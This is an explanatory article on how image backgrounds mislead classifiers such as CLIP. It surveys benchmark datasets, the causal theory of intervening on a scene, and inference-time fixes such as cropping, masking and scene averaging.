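# Changing the background at inference to detect and correct context errors in image classifiers

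## Why backgrounds mislead image classifiers, and what can be changed at inference

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs with labels or captions. In these photographs, objects usually appear in typical settings, such as cows on grass, camels in deserts and gulls over the sea. A network can lower its training error by associating the label "cow" with the grass as well as the animal, and ordinary training does nothing to separate the two. The resulting errors appear only when a cow is somewhere other than on grass.

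CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to written descriptions, often labels a land bird such as a sparrow "waterbird" when there is a lake behind it. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a large version of CLIP to classify several thousand bird pictures as either land bird or waterbird. The model labeled land birds correctly 95.3% of the time when the background was land, but only 52.5% of the time when it was water, which is barely better than guessing.

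The bird is the foreground, the part of the image that shows the object to be classified. Everything else, including scenery and other objects, is the background, or context. The water is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when circumstances change.

A network can rely on the background even when the object is clearly visible. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) points out that many solutions fit the training data almost equally well, and that training tends to end at one that needs little capacity. For example, the colour of grass is easier to encode than the shape of a cow. The background also holds a good deal of real information about the class. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on pictures of nine broad classes with the object blacked out or covered over. The networks still classified around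 40 to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

The background often helps identify an object. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a particular dog that is hard to identify without seeing its owners next to it. The background can also mislead, as with the paper's example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard. In two other examples, CLIP labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" and the whole picture "car", but it labelled a crop of an apple "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%. Always keeping the background or always discarding it would therefore get one of these two images wrong.

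### How CLIP chooses a class

Most of the recent work on changing scenes at inference uses CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each is a network that turns its input into an embedding, a vector of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with their accompanying texts, so that the embeddings of an image and its own text are close together in a shared space and those of mismatched pairs are far apart.

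Classification then needs no further training, so it is called zero-shot classification. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) describes the procedure. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. These vectors take the place of the learned weights in an ordinary classifier. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector as well. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each prompt's vector (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) and picks the class with the highest score.

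This procedure summarises the whole scene in the image vector without marking which part matters, so a lake contributes to the score whether or not it should. The class prompts are also associated with backgrounds. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, measured how close these prompts lie to prompts that describe only the surroundings. The land bird prompt had a similarity of 0.75 to land and 0.66 to water, while the waterbird prompt had a similarity of 0.65 to land and 0.70 to water.

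Peng and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training objective. They measure how strongly an object x and a scene z are associated using pointwise mutual information, log [p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z))], which is zero when the two appear together only as often as chance predicts. They derive that, for pairs well above zero, each training step moves the scene's vector towards the vector of the object's name. For example, the vector for an ocean scene moves towards the one for "albatross", so an image of empty ocean then gets some albatross score. Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, found a matching pattern in CLIP's output. Across 1,500 images, the full image tended to resemble more closely whichever class the surroundings alone resembled more.

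### What can change while the weights stay fixed

Inference is when a trained model processes new input. A scene intervention deliberately changes the background of that input, or the background's representation inside the model, without changing the model's weights. These interventions range from crude to elaborate.

Cropping is the simplest change. A detector draws a box around the object and the classifier receives only what is inside, which still includes some background in the corners. Masking follows the object's outline instead. A segmentation model marks the object's pixels, and a fill, often black, replaces the rest. Blurring alters the background less, but a blurred lake is still blue. Random noise removes the colour as well, but its embedding may still be closer to one class than another. To address this, Wu and Cai neutralise the background by adjusting it in small steps until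 its embedding is equally similar to every class prompt, to within 0.001, and then put the object back.

Other changes supply a new scene. Xiao and colleagues made composites by cutting objects out and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs, some of the same class and some of a random class. The same-class composites serve as a control because they have the same cut-and-paste flaws but a suitable scene, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions is due to the scene. An image generator can also paint a new scene around the object, including settings nobody has photographed, but it may repaint part of the object too. Content preservation is the extent to which an edit leaves intact the information the model needs to identify the object, and every change on this list can fail to preserve this information.

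The last option leaves the pixels unchanged. Peng and colleagues use CLIP's internal representations of parts of the image to estimate one vector for the object and one for its surroundings, then blend the object's vector with vectors of other scenes. The collection of scenes a method draws from is its context pool. Theirs can be landscape photographs, the surroundings of other images in the same batch, or written scene descriptions that CLIP's text encoder converts to vectors. The method is attractive because it adds little computation. They put the addition at 2 to 4 million operations per image, compared with 1 trillion to 1,000 trillion for methods that edit pixels.

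All of these changes can be used to check an answer or to correct it. A check compares the model's output for the untouched picture (the full-image prediction) with its output after the change. A flip is a change in the predicted class, and the flip rate is the share of background changes that cause one. Counting flips doesn't require correct labels, so a check can run on unlabeled pictures. But a flip doesn't show which answer was wrong. The surroundings misled the model in the apple picture, while the crop misled it in the car picture. Judging whether a flip shows that the scene caused the first answer requires causal theory, and the conclusion depends on the edit having left the object unchanged.

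When the correct labels are known, one can also tell whether the background helped or hurt a prediction. Xiao and colleagues compare the full-image prediction with a background-only prediction and an object-only prediction, which they approximate by placing the object on a random background. If the full image and the background give the right class but the object does not, the model needed the background. If only the object gives the right class, the background caused the error.

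Correction goes further than detection by giving a new answer. Janouskova and colleagues keep either the crop's label or the full image's, whichever has the higher confidence after weighting for how object-like the region looks. Peng and colleagues add the scores from the original image and the recombined images. Wu and Cai classify the neutralised image instead of the original. Detection can stop at a warning, but correction always produces an answer, even when the predictions it relies on are poor.

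The main alternative to changing the background at inference is to retrain the model on pictures with altered backgrounds, which requires training data and choosing the backgrounds in advance. When Xiao and colleagues did this, accuracy rose by 17.3 percentage points on pictures with random backgrounds but fell on the original pictures.

### The test sets that recur

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, the most widely used of these test sets, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a large set of landscape and interior pictures. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as land birds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Two kinds of bird on two kinds of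 background make four groups. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 pictures. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on that imbalanced training set, so any association it has between water and waterbirds comes from the captioned web images used in its pretraining. For CLIP, the test images therefore measure background associations learned from other data.

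The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars. Each image is a composite of a car and two shortcuts, an urban or rural background and a second object that suggests town or country, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the second object agrees with the class with probability 0.95 in the skewed data, while the validation and test sets, of 1,000 images each, cover all the combinations. Because each image is built from layers, an experimenter can replace the background without changing the car's outline, pose or size.

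Misleading background and object cues reduce accuracy far more together than separately. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy for an ordinarily trained network on familiar combinations. Accuracy falls by 8.3 points when the background is misleading, 10.1 points when the object is, and 61.4 points when both are.

NICO has more than 25,000 real photographs of 19 kinds of animal and vehicle, each in ten contexts such as "dog on grass". COCO-GB regroups everyday photographs to test whether the objects around a person affect a model's prediction of that person's gender; one version has equal numbers of men and women in balanced settings. CounterAnimal pairs each animal with a common background, on which CLIP does well, and a rare one, on which it does markedly worse. Spawrious contains synthetic pictures of dog breeds whose usual backgrounds change between training and test. Hard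 ImageNet takes classes whose surroundings are an unusually strong cue from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and includes outlines of the objects.

Composites let the experimenter change the background while keeping the object the same, but they are less realistic than photographs. If a bird is pasted in front of a bamboo forest with a hard cut edge, a drop in accuracy may be partly due to the edge. NICO's photographs have natural edges, but its pictures of a dog on grass and a dog in snow show different dogs, so a difference in accuracy between them may not be due to the background alone.

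### Accuracy, and figures that do not line up

Here are the four groups of Waterbirds for untreated CLIP in the version called ViT-L/14, as Peng and colleagues report them.

| Bird | Background | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | Land | 95.3% |
| Land bird | Water | 52.5% |
| Waterbird | Land | 71.0% |
| Waterbird | Water | 92.5% |

Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly, here 75.7%. This is lower than the plain mean of the four rows, 77.8%, because land birds are the more numerous class. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the weakest row, 52.5%. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, about 23 points. A large gap means that the average conceals low accuracy in at least one group, but a small gap doesn't mean the model is good, since a model that is equally bad on every group has a gap of zero.

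The group with the lowest accuracy varies by model. For ViT-H/14, the largest CLIP model that Peng and colleagues tested, it is waterbirds on land, at 41.3%. Comparing worst-group accuracy across models may therefore mean comparing different kinds of mistakes.

Averages and gaps depend on how they are calculated. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the skewed training set. Applied to the table above, that rule would raise the average to roughly 93% and the gap to about 40 points, even though the predictions stay the same. On UrbanCars, the overall average that Peng and colleagues report for CLIP equals the unweighted mean of three subsets: familiar images, images with a misleading background, and images with a misleading object. It seems to exclude the hardest case, images in which both cues mislead. For COCO-GB, "gap" means the difference in accuracy between women and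 men.

Reported scores differ even for the untreated model. For CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Peng and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 52.5%, while Wu and Cai, in the same year, report 45.3%. Peng and colleagues used openly released weights trained on about two billion captioned images, with 80 prompts per class. Wu and Cai used OpenAI's weights and one prompt per class. (Chuang and colleagues had already reported the same average, worst-group accuracy and gap as Wu and Cai in 2023.) Neither set-up consistently scores higher. With the smaller ViT-B/16, Peng and colleagues report 50.9% and Wu and Cai 25.8%, but with ViT-B/32 Peng and colleagues report 34.6% and Wu and Cai 41.5%.

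Prompt wording alone can produce differences of this size. In *Cross-modality debiasing* (2024), untreated CLIP classifies celebrity faces by hair colour, and its worst-group accuracy rises from 49.2% with the template "a photo of []" to 67.1% with "picture of [] hair people". Many published improvements are smaller than this 17.9-point difference. A method can therefore be safely compared only with the untreated model in the same paper, using the same weights and prompts.

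Waterbirds also exists in more than one version. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some of the background scenes already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird, and that some land species were mislabelled. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) counts three mislabelled species and reports results on both the original and a corrected version. With ordinary training, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on their cleaned version, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original. The cleaning may not explain the whole difference, because Sagawa and colleagues' own figure for ordinary training ranged from 6.7% to 60.0% depending on how long they trained and how strongly they penalised large weights.

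## What causal theory says a change of scene can show

When a new background changes a prediction, whether the old background caused the first prediction depends on how the object, the background and the prediction affect one another. The standard way to represent these relationships is a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. A missing arrow represents the assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives rules for using such a graph to determine which causal effects can be calculated from data.

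### The graph for an image classifier

In the graph that Peng and colleagues draw for CLIP, arrows run from the image to the object, X, and to the scene, Z. They start at the image because the model has to get both X and Z from pixels alone, even though the bird and the lake existed before the photograph. Three routes lead to the prediction, Y. A good classifier would use the arrow from X to Y, while the arrow from Z to Y is the shortcut. The third route is the interaction between X and Z, which is the part of the score that neither the bird nor the lake would produce alone. A dashed line between X and Z shows that they often appeared together in the training photographs, without either causing the other.

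The object is therefore connected to the prediction both by its own effect and by a path that runs backwards from the object to the image, then forwards through the scene to the prediction. Pearl calls this a back-door path because it begins with an arrow that points at the object. Isolating the object's effect requires holding fixed a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and contains nothing the object causes. The scene meets both conditions in this graph, but it would fail the second if the object shaped the scene, as when a swimming duck makes ripples. Replacing the duck with a sparrow should then remove the ripples too, so holding them fixed would hide part of the duck's effect.

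### Observing an object and placing it

*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) distinguishes conditioning on a variable from intervening on it. Conditioning on "land bird" means looking only at the land birds in a collection, most of which have land behind them. Intervening, written do(x), means putting a land bird into the picture regardless of the scene.

The two lead to different averages. Conditioning weights each scene by how often it accompanies the object:

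p(Y | x) = Σ_z p(Y | x, z) p(z | x)

Intervening deletes every arrow into X. This leaves the frequency of each scene, p(z), as it was, along with the output's response to each combination of object and scene, p(Y | x, z). With the arrows gone, the object no longer carries information about the scene, so p(z | x) becomes p(z). The result is the adjustment formula:

p(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(Y | x, z) p(z)

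In words, take the model's response to the object in each scene, then average the responses with weights that ignore the object.

CLIP classifies the land birds of Waterbirds with 95.3% accuracy on land backgrounds and 52.5% on water, and the same responses give different average accuracies depending on how the two backgrounds are weighted. Weighting them by how often they occur with land birds in the training images (95% land) gives 93.2%. The adjustment formula weights them by how often they occur across all the training images (about 74% land), which gives 84.2%. Equal weights give 73.9%.

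For a computer program, this average needs very little causal theory. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that a program's inputs cause its output by construction. To find the effect of setting some inputs, one can set them, draw the rest from their usual joint distribution and run the program, regardless of what causes the inputs in the outside world.

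They also show how conditioning can mislead. Their example has two yes-or-no inputs that always agree and a function that uses only the first. The equivalent for images is a model that doesn't use backgrounds, with data in which water appears behind every waterbird and no land bird. The model predicts "waterbird" for every picture with water but for only half of all pictures, so the water seems to matter. With conditioning, a Shapley calculation, which divides credit for an output among the inputs, gives the unused input a credit of 1/4. Drawing the first input without regard to the second gives the correct credit of zero.

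*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the two approaches on a bank's model of loan default. Changing the inputs that the interventional version ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk much more than changing those the conditional version ranked highest. So averaging over scenes is the better choice for auditing a particular model.

### The model's response and the true label

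Y in the formula is the model's output, and Janzing and colleagues state that it is not a property of the outside world. The formula therefore describes how the model would respond to this bird across scenes, but does not by itself identify the bird. If a model mistakes a gull's shape for a pigeon's, it may answer "pigeon" in front of every background, giving it a flip rate of zero even though every answer is wrong.

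If changing an input changes a model's output, that does not generally show that the input causes the real outcome. For example, a model may predict more drownings when given a higher figure for ice cream sales, even though ice cream does not cause drowning. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that, under demanding conditions, an input has a non-zero average effect on the model's output exactly when it is a direct cause of the real outcome. The independences in the data must match those in the causal graph, and the model must have learned the true conditional probabilities exactly. The inputs must also include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects.

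In image classification, the outcome is the label that a person would give. If people judge a bird by its body alone, a model that met these conditions would not respond to the lake. A response to the lake therefore means that the labellers used the lake too, that the model has not learned the probabilities of their labels, or that the inputs lack something the labellers relied on. The flip alone does not show which explanation is correct. Cheng and colleagues also show that this causal interpretation fails altogether if some direct cause of the label, such as a birdsong the labeller heard, leaves no trace in the inputs.

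*Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect of an image on its true label. In its causal graph, X is the whole image and Y is the human label. Underlying concepts, such as a wing or flippers, shape both the image and the label, while nuisance factors such as the background shape only the image. The paper proves that p(Y | X), which ordinary training estimates, changes when the pairing of birds with backgrounds changes. The causal effect p(Y | do(X)) stays the same as long as the labellers and the concepts do. But the paper also proves that images and labels alone cannot determine this effect, because mechanisms with different effects can produce identical data.

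The estimate of the causal effect depends on three assumptions. First, every image splits into features that labellers use and spurious features. Second, the model's representation of an image keeps all the features that labellers use. Third, a network given the representation of one image and the pixels of another gives the same answer as a labeller would for an image that combined the features labellers use from the first with the spurious features from the second. Under these assumptions, the causal effect is the average of the network's answers over many second images.

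To build such a network, Mao and colleagues train a small classifier that takes an existing representation and a bag of patches, which are small pieces of an image that keep colour and texture but lose most of the shape. Because the classifier has little capacity, it tends to take texture and surroundings from the patches and shape from the representation. At inference, the patches come from 256 random images for each of ten samples of the representation, and averaging removes their influence.

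On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.0% with ordinary training to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from the new classifier, which reached 71.6% with a single pass. Averaging over other images added the remaining 6.3 points. The result supports the averaging step but is weaker evidence for methods that do no training.

### Total effect and total direct effect

Besides averaging over scenes, the other way to use the graph is to keep the original scene and subtract its contribution, an idea from the study of direct and indirect effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the total effect of X as the change in the outcome when X changes and everything downstream responds. A direct effect is the change that remains when the intermediate variables stay fixed. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies,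 which themselves encourage thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how many of its users would otherwise become pregnant. Pearl considers the direct effect easier to carry from one population to another because it doesn't depend on that number.

The size of a direct effect can depend on the level at which the intermediate variable is held. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, so the effect is zero. The total direct effect holds aspirin at its level under treatment, so the effect is a full recovery. The total direct effect therefore includes what the treatment and the aspirin achieve together. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland defined the "pure"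 direct effect in 1992, and Pearl later adopted it under the name "natural".

Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, applied the total direct effect to scene-graph generation, in which a program lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them. A model trained on lopsided labels tends to describe a dog standing on a surfboard as merely "on" it. Tang and colleagues run the trained model twice. In the second run they replace the visual features of the dog and the surfboard with zeros or an average, but keep the two class names and the rest of the image. They then subtract the second set of scores from the first:

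TDE = Y_x(u) − Y_x̄,z(u)

Here u is the picture, x the real visual features, x̄ the blank ones and z the class names. The class names come from the visual features, so blanking the features would normally change the names too. The total effect includes this change. The total direct effect holds the names fixed at "dog" and "surfboard", so it also removes the bias from those particular names. The method adds no parameters. It raised accuracy on most relations and lowered it on a few, such as "on", largely because the model now gave more specific answers such as "standing on".

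Peng and colleagues use the same subtraction on a different graph. Their Z is the scene, which the object does not cause, so blanking the object does not change the scene. In that graph, the object's total, natural direct and total direct effects are all equal. Peng and colleagues, however, use "total effect" to mean a comparison with a picture in which both object and scene are blank. Their total direct effect is the score for the whole image minus the score for the background alone.

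### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to compare subtraction with averaging. A classifier is shown a land bird photographed on water. Its score measures the evidence for "land bird" over "waterbird", so the model answers "waterbird" when the score is negative. A blank image scores zero. The bird alone contributes +1.0, water contributes −1.8 and land +1.8. The interaction between bird and background contributes −0.4 on water and +0.4 on land.

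*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula for an interaction. Here, we calculate it from four predictions by taking the score for the whole image, subtracting the scores for the scene alone and the object alone, and adding the score for a blank image. For the image on water, the interaction is −1.2 + 1.8 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.4.

| Calculation | Working | Score | Answer |
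|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1.0 − 1.8 − 0.4 | −1.2 | Waterbird (wrong) |
| Subtract the background-only score | −1.2 + 1.8 | +0.6 | Land bird |
| Average over 50% water, 50% land | 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 × 3.2 | +1.0 | Land bird |
| Average over 80% water, 20% land | 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 3.2 | −0.32 | Waterbird (wrong) |
| Same 80/20 pool, subtracting each scene's own score | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.4 | +0.76 | Land bird |

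Subtracting the background-only score removes the −1.8 that the water contributes by itself. It leaves the bird's +1.0 and the −0.4 from the interaction between bird and water, because the background-only score doesn't include that interaction. Averaging across scenes combines negative interactions with positive ones, so they mostly cancel. In the even pool, they cancel completely, and so do the scenes' own scores.

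In the 80% water pool they don't cancel. The average contains more water than land, and the model makes the same mistake. With these numbers, the plain average fails once water makes up more than about 73% of the pool. Subtracting each new scene's own score fixes this, because the mix of scenes then affects only the interaction. The result can't fall below +0.6, even if every scene in the pool is water. Peng and colleagues include this correction in their CLIP method.

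Keeping the interaction can make the result worse. If the interaction were −1.2 on water, instead of −0.4, and +1.2 on land, subtraction would give 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is wrong, while an even average would still give +1.0. Tang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both treat part of the context's influence as worth keeping. That is an empirical claim about a particular model and task, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

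The adjustment formula averages probabilities, but the example averages scores, and the two averages can favour different labels. The logistic function converts the bird's scores to a 23% probability of "land bird" on a water background and 96% on a land background. In a pool of backgrounds that is 70% water, the average score is +0.12, which favours "land bird", but the average probability of "land bird" is 45%, which favours "waterbird".

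Subtraction has the same problem when there are several classes. Peng and colleagues subtract scores instead of probabilities, partly on the grounds that the logistic function preserves order. It preserves the order of scores, but not the order of differences between scores. If one class's score rises from 3 to 5 and another's rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the first has the larger increase in score, but its probability rises by only 4 percentage points, compared with 24 for the second. Subtracting scores is reasonable, but it measures a slightly different quantity from the one in the formula.

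### The assumptions behind the calculations

The example assumes that object and scene are separable. Peng and colleagues justify this by splitting CLIP's image vector into an object part, a scene part, an interaction and a remainder. They define the object part as the average vector of all images containing the object, and the scene part as the average of all images with that scene. They argue that the parts are mutually orthogonal, meaning that none overlaps with another. One step of the proof replaces the average scene part among images of a given object with the average over all images. This replacement is valid if objects and scenes are independent, but in that case there would be no shortcut for the method to correct.

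When object and scene are correlated, the definition can produce an interaction where none exists. Suppose a model adds +1 or −1 for the bird and +1 or −1 for the scene, with no interaction, and the two agree in 95% of images. The average waterbird image then scores 1.9, because most waterbird images include water, and so does the average water scene. A waterbird on water scores 2, so the definition gives an interaction of 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 = −1.8. The error arises because the object part already includes some of the scene's effect. This weakens the theoretical argument for the split but not necessarily the method, which estimates the two parts from patches of the individual image. Mao and colleagues likewise concede that their split may not hold in every setting.

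The edit must also leave the object intact. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell state the more general assumption that an intervention has no side effects. In their example, forcing a drug on someone with religious objections may affect recovery differently from prescribing it. If a mask cuts off a bird's legs, that is a side effect, because the score changes for a reason other than the scene.

Subtraction also requires that the background-only image contain no object. If traces of the bird add 0.7 to the background-only score in the example, that score becomes −1.1, and subtraction gives −0.1, which is wrong. Any addition above 0.6 reverses the answer. Researchers can check whether any of the object remains by measuring the edited images, but not from the causal formulas.

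The model's output must also be meaningful for new pairings of object and background. Pearl defines a causal effect as identifiable if one can calculate it uniquely from any positive distribution, meaning one in which every combination has a nonzero probability. If no photograph shows a camel on sea ice, the data contain nothing about p(Y | camel, sea ice). A classifier will still return a number for such a composite, but the number may reflect the image's unfamiliarity more than the influence of the ice. Peng and colleagues expect the interaction between object and background to be weak for pairings that were rare or absent in training. A weak interaction would be harmless if the object's own contribution stayed the same. One can test whether it does by comparing composites with real photographs of rare pairings.

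Finally, the right weights for the pool depend on the purpose. To predict accuracy in use, the weights should match the scenes the classifier will meet. To test whether an answer stays the same across kinds of scenery, each kind should count equally. Peng and colleagues assume uniform sampling, which gives every item in the pool the same weight. If 80 of 100 landscape photographs show lakes, uniform weights still produce the 80% water pool in the table. Their method also favors scenes that resemble neither the object nor the original background. This makes the pool more varied, but an average over it is no longer an average over any natural population of scenes.

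### When the scene is real evidence

Even if every assumption holds, removing the scene's influence may be a mistake. Suppose an object is so blurred or distant that it fits two equally common classes equally well, and the scene favours one of them 9 to 1. Choosing the class the scene favours will be wrong 10% of the time. Without the scene, one can only guess, so the best achievable error rises to 50%. Averaging over a balanced pool gives each class a probability of one half. Subtraction gives the same result, because the whole score came from the scene.

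Suppose the scores in the worked example were accurate log-odds for the pictures the classifier is given. The score of −1.2 would then mean that 77% of pictures with that score show waterbirds, so "waterbird" would be the best guess, though wrong for this bird. Correcting the answer makes sense only if the link between scene and class is weaker in use than the model's scores imply. For the completely ambiguous object, following the scene beats guessing as long as the scene points to the right class more than half the time. If it does so only 10% of the time in a new setting, following it gives the wrong class 90% of the time, and the picture alone doesn't show which setting it comes from.

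Tang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that predictions based on the classes of two objects alone scored 30.1% on a standard measure of relation detection. The best systems of the time scored only 1.1 to 1.5 points more. Such class statistics rule out absurd answers, like an apple wearing a hat.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that removing a spurious feature can lower the accuracy of linear models with more parameters than training examples. This can happen even when every class appears equally often with every value of the feature, so that the feature carries no information about the class. Removal can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. Experiments on toxic comments and celebrity photographs were consistent with the theory. The results concern models trained without the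 feature, so they don't apply directly to a fixed model whose input is edited.

Mao and colleagues' experiments show a similar drawback at inference. On handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, a single pass of their classifier was 97.4% accurate when the colours matched the digits as they had in training, and 38.8% accurate when they didn't. Averaging over other images raised accuracy on the mismatched digits to 51.4% but lowered it on the matched ones to 82.9%. On Waterbirds, the same averaging left accuracy on familiar pictures unchanged at 96.8%.

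## Experiments that remove or neutralise the background

The most direct scene intervention is to remove the background and classify what is left. Most methods that do this raise CLIP's worst-group accuracy, but the gain depends on what replaces the background and whether the method finds the right object.

### Cropping to the object

*Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a canoe that CLIP misclassifies because most of the picture is water. The method first runs CLIP on the whole picture and keeps its five best guesses. A detector that finds objects from their names draws a box for each guess, and the method keeps the highest-scoring box. CLIP then chooses among the five classes again, using only a crop around that box.

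The crop is wider than the box, because a tight box usually gave worse results. Its width is w_box + α(w_image − w_box), where α is 0 for the bare box and 1 for the whole image. The standard α is 0.2, so a box 100 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image becomes a crop of about 125 pixels.

With CLIP ViT-L/14 and 919 ImageNet classes, cropping barely changed overall accuracy, from 75.2% to 75.0%. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.0% on images where the object filled at most a fifth of the picture. Averaging the scores of 11 crops, from the bare box to the full image, raised accuracy on these images to 66.9%, so some context was still useful.

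Saranrittichai and colleagues also cut ten random crops from each picture, each at least 90% as wide as the original. CLIP ViT-B/32 gave all ten crops the same label for only about 60% of pictures. A label change after a background edit may therefore be due to a slight reframing. A fair check would compare how often labels change after background edits with how often they change after edits that leave the scene alone.

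In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much perfect framing could improve accuracy. They made 324 versions of each ImageNet picture by combining 36 sizes with nine positions, and counted a picture as correct if the model labelled any version correctly. By this measure, the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet rose from 82.6% to 98.9%. Random guessing with 324 attempts at 1,000 classes would reach 32.4%. With 36 well-chosen versions, the model still reached 97.9%, compared with 3.6% for guessing, so luck explains little of the gain.

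These figures are upper bounds, because picking the successful version requires knowing the correct label. A simpler rule, always zooming in on the centre, raised the accuracy of every network trained on ImageNet but not CLIP's. Taesiri and colleagues conclude that CLIP needs some background and struggles with tightly cropped objects.

### Masking the picture or the features

In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) tested masks on the task of identifying a bird's species from 200 options, which is harder than the usual Waterbirds task. They used a segmentation network to remove the backgrounds. They trained only the final layer of pretrained networks on ordinary bird photographs, then tested the networks on other photographs and on the Waterbirds composites.

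| Network | Photographs | Photographs, masked | Composites | Composites, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.0% | 77.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B | 89.2% | 87.7% | 76.7% | 83.0% |
| ViT-L | 89.8% | 88.9% | 80.8% | 85.6% |

Masking the background at inference improved accuracy on composites with misleading backgrounds but reduced it on ordinary photographs. The convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, gained only 2.6 points on the composites and lost 10.5 on the photographs. Some of that loss could come from removing useful context, such as a species' habitat, but most of it seems to come from the unfamiliar look of masked pictures. When Aniraj and colleagues trained the final layer on masked pictures instead, the network's accuracy on masked photographs rose from 77.5% to 85.7%. With the same training, ViT-L reached 91.1%, above its accuracy on the original photographs.

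They also tried late masking, in which the network processes the whole picture and the mask then deletes the features at background positions. Training the final layer on these features improved ConvNeXt-B from 66.0% to 78.0% on composites but didn't improve ViT-B. A vision transformer (ViT) splits a picture into patches that exchange information at every layer, so by the last layer the vectors at the bird's position can contain information about the lake. Masking the pixels before they enter the network avoids this. ViT-B reached 86.9% with masked pictures in both training and testing.

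### Finding the object with CLIP alone

Cropping and masking usually require a separate detector or segmentation model. *Think Twice* (Lu, Pan and Wang, 2025) uses CLIP itself to find the object. Its method, Test-Time Reasoning, starts from the vectors that CLIP's image encoder computes for the patches of a picture. For ViT-L/14 there are 256 patches, each with a vector of 768 numbers.

The method keeps the patch vectors of recent images in a queue, which holds 28 images for Waterbirds. Principal component analysis finds the three directions along which these vectors vary most, and the method reduces each patch of the current image to its coordinates along them. K-means clustering then sorts the patches into three segments, which might be the bird, the water and the sky. For each segment, the method makes a copy of the image with everything outside it set to zero.

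CLIP compares the three copies with a general prompt, "a photo of a bird", and the closest match becomes the object segment. CLIP then classifies that segment with the usual prompts for land birds and waterbirds. The user has to know what kind of object the picture shows, but not which shortcut to remove.

The supplement to *Think Twice* reports worst-group accuracy for a small and a large version of CLIP. The CelebA task is to classify celebrity faces by hair colour, and the MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs.

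| Test set | ViT-B/32 | With reasoning | ViT-H/14 | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.7% | 61.8% | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| UrbanCars | 16.8% | 22.8% | 6.8% | 58.8% |
| CelebA | 78.9% | 81.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| MetaShift | 88.6% | 90.2% | 81.7% | 89.5% |

The UrbanCars results differ sharply between the two models, partly because their patches differ in size. ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, compared with 256 for ViT-H/14, and often fails to separate the car from a nearby object such as a stop sign. The untreated ViT-H/14 also misclassified 93% of its worst group in a two-class task, so it had a strong bias to correct.

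The method takes longer than ordinary classification. About three quarters of the added time comes from the extra pass through the image encoder that fills the queue, and the rest comes from finding the segment.

Lu and colleagues apply the same procedure to skin lesions, where the shortcut is coloured patches in the picture, and to chest X-rays, where the shortcut is a support device such as a tube. They change only the prompts and a few settings. But a tube can lie across the lung, so removing everything outside the lung would not remove the tube.

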